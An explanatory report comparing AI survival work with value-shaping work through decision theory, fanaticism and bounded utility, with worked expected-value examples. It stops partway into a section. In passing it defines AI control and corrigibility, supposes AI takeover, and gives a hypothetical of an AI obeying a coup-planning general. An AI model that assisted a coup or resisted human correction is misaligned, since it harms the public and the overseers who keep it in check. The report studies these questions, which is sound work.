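# Fanaticism and bounded utility in choosing between survival and value-shaping AI work

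## The choice between survival work and value-shaping work

Artificial intelligence (AI) may affect both how long humanity lasts and what kind of future it has. Some people working on these effects try to prevent human extinction or the loss of human control to AI systems. Others try to improve the futures in which humanity survives, chiefly by influencing the values of AI systems and of the people who direct them. Where additional researchers and money should go depends partly on how much progress they would make on each problem. It also depends on ethics and decision theory. On some views about value, the best achievable future is billions of times better than a merely pleasant one, so a slight chance of reaching it could outweigh a far larger chance of preventing extinction.

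In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some gamble with an arbitrarily tiny chance of a good enough outcome. Anyone who rejects it needs another way to weigh small chances of extremely good outcomes. One option is bounded utility, which sets an upper limit on how much any outcome can count in a decision.

### Two kinds of project

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls the two aims Surviving and Flourishing. He gives them roughly similar priority. He thinks Flourishing has more room for improvement and fewer people working on it, but may well be harder to change.

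Survival work lowers the chance of extinction, or of an AI takeover that would leave a future worth about nothing. Some of it is technical, such as control and corrigibility, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) briefly defines. Control means arranging things so that an AI system could do no serious harm even if it tried, for instance by having other AI systems check its actions and alert people who can shut it down. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Other survival work relies more on negotiation than engineering. For example, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an organisation to broker deals with AI models. A model whose goals differ from those its developers intended, but which is too weak to seize power alone, would get something it wants in return for disclosing the mismatch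 and helping to fix it. Survival work also includes governance research. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out several scenarios for how the world might regulate AI, with questions about what would make each viable and what success would look like.

Value-shaping work steers the values of AI systems, or of those who direct them, so that the future goes better if humanity survives. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) describes a case in which humanity survives either way, but the character of an AI system affects who rules. A general who plans a coup tells the AI system that manages a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. A system that follows every instruction not expressly forbidden will comply if nobody thought to forbid this one. A system with a different character recognizes the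 planned coup, refuses, and reports it.

AI companies already make choices of this sort. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set principles from model specifications against each other. These specifications are companies' documents on how their models should behave. Leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI ranked the competing values differently, and the specifications themselves contained thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. So developers have some latitude over their models' values, though the experiment does not show whether such differences will outlast the current generation. Some value-shaping work concerns people instead of machines. It includes working out what rights AI systems should have before the habit of owning them becomes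 difficult to change, and preventing a small group from using AI to take power and impose its values on everyone else.

### People and money

The two kinds of work draw on the same few funders. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, lists eleven with about 110 staff in all, 70 of them at one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Several fund both kinds of work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, for example, supports efforts against the misuse of AI and research on the welfare of AI systems.

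Staff time is scarcer than money. In its May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and one fewer hire usually means that the money sits in an account for another year. A reader objected that he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million at once. Coefficient replied that some good organisations fall below its bar for returns and others wait in a queue that nobody has time to clear. New staff would spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders, in areas that include AI character and information security. A grantmaker who spends weeks looking for someone to evaluate the character of AI models has less time to look for someone to build better monitoring or to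 verify international agreements.

Donors face the choice more directly. The adviser Longview Philanthropy offers large donors a Frontier AI Fund and a Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on the wellbeing of AI systems. In a comment on Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, one reader endorsed the first fund but was barely positive about the second, expecting it to pay for research with no clear path to either averting takeover or improving the long-term future. The fund's manager replied that his goal was a good long-term future given no takeover, and that he also cared about averting takeover but gave it less weight. Neither quantified how much either fund could change, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

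### Where AI blurs the line

The division between survival work and value-shaping work would be fairly clean for an asteroid, since people would either survive the impact or not. But an AI system that displaced humanity might go on to build something that matters.

Definitions of extinction differ on whether it matters what replaces humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) spells out the strict biological sense, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive, so a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors doesn't count. In the essay "No Easy Eutopia", Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill also require that no morally valuable successor replaces humans. If humans died out and a thriving AI civilisation followed, a biologist would call it extinction, but Moorhouse and MacAskill would not. If instead a few thousand people lived on in a corner of a galaxy that AI systems had filled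 with paperclips, neither definition would count this as extinction, even though almost everything of value would be gone. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill therefore counts anything that soon locks the world into a future of near-zero value as not surviving.

Whether preventing an AI takeover is survival work or value-shaping work depends on what would follow the takeover. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. To call the takeover bad for the long term, one has to judge that civilisation worse than the human one it replaced. If it would contain nothing of value, the takeover is equivalent to extinction, and preventing it is survival work. If it would contain worthwhile lives, or AI systems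 with worthwhile aims, the takeover leads to a surviving future, though perhaps a poor one. Preventing it then replaces one surviving future with another, which makes it value-shaping work by this measure, although most people in the field would call it survival work. Conversely, giving AI systems better values is survival work if it means that a takeover would leave a flourishing AI civilisation instead of a worthless one, because it makes a worthless future less likely.

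Philosophers disagree about what makes a successor valuable. Most who write on the moral status of AI base it on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If sentience is necessary for value, a civilisation of unfeeling machines is worth nothing, however sophisticated. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without sentience could still be a person on the political philosopher John Rawls's account, which requires only a sense of justice and a conception of the good. If that is right, a takeover by unfeeling machines would not automatically be equivalent to extinction. But even if such persons have moral status, it does not follow that a galaxy full of them would be good.

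Even true extinction may not leave the cosmos empty. MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than half, provided most other mammals survive, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this region of space at about half. Together, these estimates imply roughly a one in four chance that neither would happen. If the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than if nobody would replace us. MacAskill makes plain that these are guesses, but they are a reminder that giving extinction a value of zero is an assumption.

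Alignment research, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, often serves both aims at once. MacAskill and Davidson give several reasons why work on character could make takeover less likely. A simple aversion to holding power may be easier to instil than a detailed picture of the good, and a system with the wrong goals but a strong dislike of risk may cooperate anyway. The same work might also improve the outcome of a takeover, if the AI had acquired some of the intended values. Experiments support this overlap. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their specification before the usual alignment training. Two models that then went through identical alignment training could come out with different values, depending on the specification in those documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful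 behaviour by models acting as agents, so a single technique served both aims, at least in present-day models. Less of this will apply if alignment turns out to be very hard. Replying to a critic of *AI character is a big deal*, one of its authors conceded that the work helps only if the character developers aim for predicts the one they get.

At other points the aims conflict. A system that acts on its own moral reflection is harder to predict and correct than one that defers to its operators. MacAskill expects companies to favour deference because they fear losing control, and he thinks the trade-off between good values and corrigibility is real and possibly major.

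### Prospects, value and utility

Comparing projects with uncertain results means comparing prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each average 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A scores 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would have turned out better.

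If the scores measure how good the outcomes are, each average is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A decision-maker's utility is the number whose average she maximises, and it need not rise in proportion to value.

In a milder version of the case, drug B has an equal chance of curing the patient (value 100) or doing nothing (value 0), while drug A is certain to bring relief worth 45. The expected value of B is 50, so Jill must prescribe B if she maximises expected value. Suppose instead that she maximises expected utility, and that her utility is the square root of value. A cure then has utility 10 and no effect has utility 0, so B has an expected utility of 5. Drug A has a utility of about 6.7, so she prescribes A. She judges the drugs and the odds correctly, but gives a further improvement less weight the better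 off the patient already is. Expected utility theory permits this caution but doesn't require it, because utility can be any increasing function of value. If utility is proportional to value, maximising expected utility and maximising expected value lead to the same choices. Caution alone doesn't imply an upper limit on utility either, since the square root of value grows slowly but without bound.

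"No Easy Eutopia" uses the word "value" in a different sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by gambles. If a guarantee of some future is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, that future has a value of 0.6. That number already includes any caution about risk, so it is a utility in this report's terms.

### An example with three futures

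Suppose the long-run future has only three possible outcomes. The first, extinction or an AI takeover that leaves nothing of value, has a probability of 20% and a value of 0. The second, a modest good future, has a probability of 79%. In this future, civilisation is happy and just but stays small, for example within the solar system. It is much like the "common-sense utopia" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, with a hundred billion free and flourishing people and very little suffering. The third, the best feasible future, has a probability of 1% and a value of 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill define it as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A 1% probability fits that definition only if many futures are so close to the best that they count as ties, and the example groups these together. It leaves out futures worse than extinction.

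Utility has the same endpoints, 0 for extinction and 1 for the best feasible future. The modest future has a utility u between them.

Two projects cost the same. Project S, the survival project, lowers the probability of extinction by a small amount d. It doesn't change the relative likelihood of the surviving futures, so d is divided between them in their existing ratio of 79 to 1. Project V, the value-shaping project, leaves the probability of extinction unchanged and moves a probability of k times d from the modest future to the best one.

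| Outcome | Utility | With neither project | With project S | With project V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 20% − d | 20% |
| Modest good future | u | 79% | 79% + (79/80)d | 79% − kd |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1% | 1% + (1/80)d | 1% + kd |

If d is 0.1 percentage points, project S cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%, and nearly all of that probability shifts to the modest future. If k is one half, project V raises the chance of the best future from 1% to 1.05%. A real project that does both, as character training may, is a mixture of S and V, and its gain in expected utility is the sum of the two gains.

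All these figures are illustrative. The ratio of 79 to 1 may even be too favorable to project S. MacAskill, who credits the argument to Philip Trammell, notes that a world that needed rescuing is more likely to be badly coordinated or fragile, and so less likely to end up close to the best outcome.

The example leaves k and u open. The relative leverage of value-shaping work, k, depends on facts about institutions, AI training and how long today's choices last. The value of u depends on how good a small, happy civilisation is compared with the best that could exist, and on how much caution is reasonable when the alternative is a gamble. For every u there is a break-even k, above which project V ranks first and below which project S does.

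## How unbounded expected value ranks the two

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for putting survival first. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth, and a billion people at a time live here for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point then saves a hundred million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Bostrom called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. The philosopher David Thorstad reconstructs this arithmetic to dispute it in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

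Bostrom drew a rule of thumb called Maxipok from this kind of reasoning. Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of Maxipok, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi point out that a worldwide totalitarian regime that never falls would count as one.

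Bostrom's calculation compares survival work only with saving lives today, but value-shaping work could also affect the 10¹⁶ future lives. If humanity is going to survive anyway, a project that made those lives better by one part in a hundred million would be worth as much as the tiny cut in risk he considers.

### Surviving times Flourishing

In *Supplement*, an appendix to *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2026) represents both kinds of work in one formula, where the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S (Surviving) is the probability of survival this century, in MacAskill's broad sense, and F (Flourishing) is the average value of the future given survival.

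If S is 80% and F is 10%, which are close to MacAskill's own estimates, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best, without reducing the threats, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio of the second gain to the first is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing, here 4 × 9. The ratio is about 9,800 if S is 99% and F is 1%, but only 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%. MacAskill leans towards the high end of this range, and after allowing for uncertainty settles on a factor of about 100.

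These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which no project can do. They apply to actual projects only if the effort that removes 1% of the risk to survival would also remove 1% of the shortfall in flourishing. If the same effort would raise either one by one percentage point, then with survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, the advantage of working on flourishing falls from a factor of 36 to a factor of 8. MacAskill guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two factors roughly cancel.

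The formula also leaves out the correlation between S and F. As noted earlier, worlds in need of rescue tend to be bad ones, and a case of MacAskill's shows that this can have a large effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and F at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and F at 1%. The averages are still 20% for risk and 10% for F. But 95% of the catastrophes occur in the badly run world, so someone who prevents one has probably rescued a civilisation with poor prospects. The average value of a rescued world is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% that the plain formula implies.

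There may also be a correlation in the other direction. If computers could in principle do far more with each calculation than they do now, dangerous AI would probably arrive faster and takeover would be more likely. A good civilisation could also produce more value from the same hardware, so survival would be worth most in the worlds where takeover is most likely. MacAskill finds this argument less persuasive but calls the matter debatable.

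### Why linear views are demanding

Most people would call a rich, peaceful and free civilisation close to ideal, so an F of 10% or 1% needs defending. It is easiest to defend on a linear view, where doubling the resources always doubles the value if they are used equally well. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example.

The plainest reason is how much of the universe humanity could reach, which is about 20 billion galaxies containing around 10²² stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill reason that if nobody else would put those galaxies to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A society that stayed in the solar system would achieve far less still.

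The best future must also use its resources well. On a linear view, each region of space adds value independently of the rest, so an excellent use of one galaxy can't make up for a mediocre use of the next. How much value is lost through mediocre use depends on how widely value per unit of resources varies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think its distribution is probably fat-tailed, like that of wealth or scientific citations, where a few cases far exceed the typical one. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have made the trade.

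The evidence on quality is thin, and *Beyond Existential Risk* is more guarded about it. Perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too, which suggests a narrower spread in quality. MacAskill and Assadi also compare a guarantee of ten years as good as the best experiences of one's life with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and ten neutral years otherwise. The guarantee seems better to them, or at least not clearly worse, so by present human preferences the best possible experiences are not obviously a thousand times better than the best familiar ones. But humans did not evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of better experiences, so MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic.

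Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on size. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, because a single low factor makes the whole product low. This gap comes mostly from the choice to multiply. If value were the average of the five factors, the mean would be 0.5 and the 99.9th percentile about 0.87, so a typical future would be more than half as good as a top one. On a linear view, though, the number of galaxies alone puts the modest good future far below the best.

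### The break-even point

The example with three futures turns this gap into a ranking. Project S takes a probability d from extinction and splits it 79 to 1 between the modest future and the best, so its gain in expected utility is

d × (79u + 1) / 80.

Project V moves a probability of kd from the modest future to the best, so its gain is

kd × (1 − u).

Setting the gains equal and solving for k gives the break-even leverage:

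k* = (79u + 1) / (80(1 − u)).

Above this threshold, project V ranks first. Since d cancels, the ranking doesn't depend on how large the two projects are. The term (79u + 1)/80 is the average utility of the surviving futures. When utility equals value, this average is MacAskill's F, so k* is the value of saving a world divided by the value of turning a modest world into the best one.

On the linear view, utility equals value. Let u be 0.0001, which makes the modest future worth a ten-thousandth of the best one, a generous figure given the number of stars. Then k* = 1.0079/79.992, or about 0.0126, so project V adds more expected utility even if it shifts probability only 1/79 as much as project S. If k is one half and d is 0.1 percentage points, project S adds about 0.0000126 to expected utility and project V adds about 0.0005, roughly 40 times as much.

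More than 99% of project S's gain comes from the one rescued world in 80 that becomes the best. In effect, both projects just raise the chance of the best future, project S by d/80 and project V by kd. Making u even smaller therefore hardly changes the break-even point, which is still 0.0125 at u = 0.

The share of surviving worlds that reach the best future matters much more. k* would be about 0.5 if half of them did, and about 0.0002 if only one in ten thousand did. If rescued worlds were only a fifth as good as the average surviving one, as in MacAskill's case of the badly run world, the break-even point would fall from 0.0126 to about 0.0025.

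### Do futures cluster at the extremes?

Someone can accept that the best future is vastly better than extinction and still follow Maxipok, if hardly any futures fall between the two in value. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise as Dichotomy, the claim that the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to zero or close to some high figure, and that nothing anyone does can move it outside those two clusters. If so, a project could do a great deal of good only by moving probability from the low cluster to the high one.

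*Beyond Existential Risk* separates a project's existential impact from its trajectory impact to show what can happen without Dichotomy. The existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value the future would otherwise have had. The trajectory impact is the change in the value of the future without catastrophe, multiplied by the new probability of avoiding it. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable forever by suppressing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. If the future without catastrophe was originally worth 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government does net harm, but someone strictly following Maxipok would still form it.

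On the linear view, the three futures have values of 0, 0.0001 and 1. They fit Dichotomy almost perfectly, yet project V still wins, because the happy civilisation in the solar system belongs to the bottom cluster. MacAskill counts any future within a thousandth of zero as a failure to survive, so by his definition this modest future would be an existential catastrophe, and project V would reduce existential risk. A linear thinker could therefore follow Maxipok and spend everything on what this report calls value-shaping work. Dichotomy would favour preventing extinction and worthless takeovers only if modest futures belonged to the top cluster. They would if they tended to grow into the best futures, or if value had a low upper limit.

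Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the optimal path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might work out what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out for fear of being persuaded. A defender of convergence could respond that selfish wants are eventually satisfied. Someone who owns a galaxy has little left to buy for themselves, so even a faint wish to do good would determine how they used nearly all their remaining wealth. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect ever more star systems. Moral wishes can also be mistaken, and a sincere believer might fill space with temples. These replies show that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that it's unlikely. That matters because even a 50% chance of convergence would raise the break-even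 leverage to about 0.5.

MacAskill and Assadi's best argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. If one group controlled a third of the galaxies and used them as well as possible while the others wasted theirs, the future would be about a third as good as the best one, on a linear view. Depending on that group's share, the future's value could fall anywhere between zero and the best. Value-shaping work could then do a great deal of good without turning a modest future into the best one. It would only have to slightly enlarge the share of space controlled by people with better values, provided the division lasted.

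They also argue that, under uncertainty, averaging a distribution that has two clusters with one that doesn't produces a spread of outcomes. They admit that this argument is too quick, because the world where Dichotomy is true could dominate the average if its best outcomes would be far better. They reply that such reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who gives extra weight to the hypothesis that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than most others should give still more to the hypothesis that they are a hundred thousand times better, then ten billion times, until the expected value exceeds every finite number.

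One reader, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, roughly accepted Dichotomy but rejected the strong form of Maxipok, and worried that the paper conflated that form with a useful heuristic. Bostrom did offer Maxipok as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can have a few exceptions, such as the world government case, but it can't determine which of two well-chosen projects should come first.

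### Continuing risk and smaller populations

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is a serious danger should expect much smaller numbers than the huge ones used so far. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, which is v for this century plus the expected value of later ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%.

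Even if the value of each century rises with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only about 4.5 times the present century. If the risk is 0.2%, the same proportional cut is worth almost 50,000 times the present century. A high estimate of the risk makes survival work seem more urgent, but it also makes that work less valuable, because whatever people save now will probably perish soon.

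Thorstad sees one good way to avoid this conclusion, which is to accept the "time of perils" hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the present danger is temporary, and once humanity gets through it, extinction will remain very unlikely in every later century. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 times as much as the present century. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 27 times as much, and if it lasts fifty, only a tenth as much. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would make humanity that much safer so soon. He sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger by placing civilisation under a single power able to manage it, which is the version many people working on AI have in mind.

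All this counts against Bostrom's comparison with present-day charity, but it matters much less to the choice between projects S and V. In the *Supplement*, MacAskill multiplies the value of the future by the chance of surviving later centuries, then drops that factor because it is the same for both kinds of work. If later risk makes every surviving future a thousand times less valuable, both projects lose 99.9% of their value and k* does not change.

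The factor may not be quite the same for both. A civilisation takes much longer to fill billions of galaxies than to fill the solar system, so a constant risk per century would reduce the expected value of the best future more and raise u. But u would have to rise a great deal to change the ranking. A hundredfold increase, from 0.0001 to 0.01, raises the break-even leverage only from 0.0126 to about 0.023.

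Thorstad's objection about population is more of a threat to value-shaping work. In *Three mistakes*, he first corrects Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives for continuing risk. A risk of 20% per century reduces the estimate to about four billion lives in expectation. He then questions whether people would fill the available space even if they survived. Birth rates are below replacement level in most developed countries and falling elsewhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

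Thorstad finds a similar effect in a model of space settlement by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In Tarsney's version, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and extinction prevention beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes that a colony needs a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to leave for the next star, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

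Small populations would change the ranking, because the best future would lose most of its advantage in size. Only its advantage in quality would remain, and the evidence on that is weak. If the best future were only twice as good as the modest one, u would be 0.5 and the break-even leverage would be just over 1, so project V would have to move probability at least as easily as project S. But Geruso and Spears are extrapolating human birth rates over many centuries, and Thorstad grants that the projections could be wrong. He also leaves digital minds out of his population estimates, and their numbers might depend little on how many children people want.

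### A small credence in huge stakes

Several philosophers and bloggers have replied that such doubts can't lower the stakes enough. Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, no matter how many other credible models imply low ones. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes Bostrom's largest estimate, 10⁵² happy future people, and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. The expected number of people is then 10⁴⁸, so cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would still add 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

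The reply also applies to value-shaping work. Suppose the best future is 10,000 times as good as the modest one if humanity can spread through space, and only twice as good if it can't. With a 1% credence that it can, the best future is on average about 102 times as good as the modest one. This makes u roughly 0.0098 and the break-even leverage about 0.022, so being 99% sure that the large future is impossible less than doubles the break-even leverage.

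In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that its users assign the 1% without giving evidence for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would give that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most specific claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. The time of perils hypothesis combines the strong claims that risk is very high now, that it will fall by several orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

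He adds that each use of the gambit lowers the probability of the large payoff. If someone has 1% credence in large populations, 1% in lasting safety and 1% in the moral theory that makes both matter, and the three are independent, the combined probability is one in a million. In the example, a one-in-a-million credence in the large future makes the best future barely more than twice as good as the modest one on average. The break-even leverage rises to about 1, and value-shaping work loses most of its advantage.

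Commenting on a copy of the post, Chappell objected that Thorstad treats his own starting probabilities as the default and asks everyone else to argue for theirs. Chappell finds it far stranger to be nearly certain that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. He had also allowed for invented scenarios from the start, by excluding cases where an opposite possibility with equally high stakes cancels the first. Thorstad is right that a probability of 1% needs an argument, but so does one in a million, and neither number comes from a tested model.

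On a linear view, however, even a credence of one in a million is low enough to favor survival work only because the example makes the best future 10,000 times as good as the modest one. If the best future were 10²⁰ times as good, which is closer to what the number of stars suggests, the same credence would bring the break-even leverage back down to 0.0125.

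## What fanaticism is, and the arguments for it

On the linear view, a one-in-a-million credence in a vast future can determine which project comes first. Many people accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion, because they don't think such a small probability should matter so much. Whether they are right depends largely on whether fanaticism is true.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. V can depend on ε and v, so fanaticism implies only that some prize would be large enough, not that any particular prize is.

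Wilkinson opens with a case called Dyson's Wager, in which a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other would study how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future, in the slim hope of running blissful minds on it forever. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, although the donor will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives a version with finite stakes. A donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund a project with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The project is worth a billion lives in expectation, a million times as many as the certain option.

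Wilkinson's definition applies whichever outcome one sets at zero, so "nothing" need not mean an empty world. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes this explicit with a definition that needs no numerical scale. On his definition, fanaticism is the view that for any good outcome, any worse one and any probability above zero, some third outcome is so good that rationality requires choosing that probability of it, with the worse outcome otherwise, over the good outcome for certain. Suppose humanity could either guarantee hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice, or take a gamble with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning a prize and the immediate end of all life on Earth otherwise. A fanatic must take the gamble if the prize is good enough.

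Fanaticism also has a negative form, about avoiding losses. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) introduces it with the example of Kayla, who has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. The cough is probably an allergy, so she has probably disappointed her mother for nothing, yet her choice seems sensible. Negative fanaticism extends this reasoning without limit. For any finite loss and any probability above zero, some finite loss is so much worse that accepting the first for certain is better than running that risk of the second. Tarsney expects many people to find this less strange than the positive form, and someone could hold either without the other. Without a qualifier, "fanaticism" means the positive form.

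Expected value theory implies both forms of fanaticism if value has no upper or lower limit, since any prize above v/ε is large enough. Total utilitarianism sets no such limits. A view that ranks worlds by average wellbeing also leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how well a life can go.

### Neighbouring ideas

Fanaticism concerns only finite prizes, whereas Pascal's wager concerns an infinite one. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs any earthly sacrifice, and a fanatic will find this argument hard to resist. If some finite number of blissful lives justifies a one-in-a-trillion gamble, an infinite number at the same odds is better still. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call fanatical theories infinity-obsessed because they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite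 one.

In Pascal's mugging, an example from Bostrom, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Much of the puzzle is how far to believe him. A fanatic who maximises expected value can keep the wallet if the probability of receiving the reward falls faster than the promised reward grows. Fanaticism is a view about what to do once the probabilities are fixed, and it doesn't settle what probability to give the stranger's promise.

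Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, doesn't depend on fanaticism when the probabilities are substantial. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a thousand could still support, for the sake of future generations, a treaty that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%.

Fanatics don't have to enjoy risk. A cautious person whose utility is the square root of value is also a fanatic, but needs a larger prize to give up a sure thing for a gamble. At odds of one in a million, someone who maximises expected value needs a prize more than a million times as good as the sure thing, while the cautious person needs one more than a trillion times as good. Beckstead and Thomas explain that, within expected utility theory, caution rules out fanaticism only if it is so strong that utility has an upper limit.

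### Small chances and small changes

In the example with three futures, extinction and the best future both have non-negligible probabilities, but a project changes those probabilities only slightly. Tarsney illustrates this with voting. A voter's candidate usually has a middling chance of winning without her vote, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. If she stays at home to watch television instead, she has a pleasant hour whoever wins.

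Projects S and V, like the vote, are long shots. If d is 0.1 percentage points and k is one half, S has about a one in a thousand chance of changing which future comes about, and V has about a one in two thousand chance. A general dislike of long shots therefore counts against both projects and in favour of something like bednets.

Fanaticism matters to the choice between S and V when V gives up a large chance of survival for a slight chance of the best future. In the starkest case, humanity can either have the modest good future for certain or take a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

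Funding V instead of S is a gamble of the same shape. Compared with S, it makes extinction more likely by d, makes the best future more likely by (k − 1/80)d, and takes both amounts from the modest future. So it swaps modest futures for a gamble between the best future and extinction, in which the chance of the best is

(k − 1/80) / (k + 79/80).

If k is one half, that chance is about 33%, and a person can take it without being a fanatic. The chance drops to 0.001% only when k is about 0.01251, just above the 1/80 at which the two projects raise the probability of the best future equally. When k is about 0.01251, anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the stark gamble must rank S first.

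Even on the linear view, the gamble isn't always better. If the modest future is worth 0.0001, as assumed earlier, guaranteeing it is worth ten times as much as a 0.001% chance of a future worth 1. If the modest future is worth only 10⁻²², which is closer to one star's share of the reachable universe, the gamble is 10¹⁷ times better. Fanaticism alone doesn't settle either case, because it implies only that some future would be good enough to justify odds of 0.001%, and the best feasible future might not be that good.

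### A chain of small trades

Most people find fanaticism absurd when they first encounter it. Wilkinson distrusts that reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million. Barrett replies that the aversion to fanaticism grows firmer the more one thinks about it. Defenders of fanaticism therefore try to derive it from principles that its opponents already accept.

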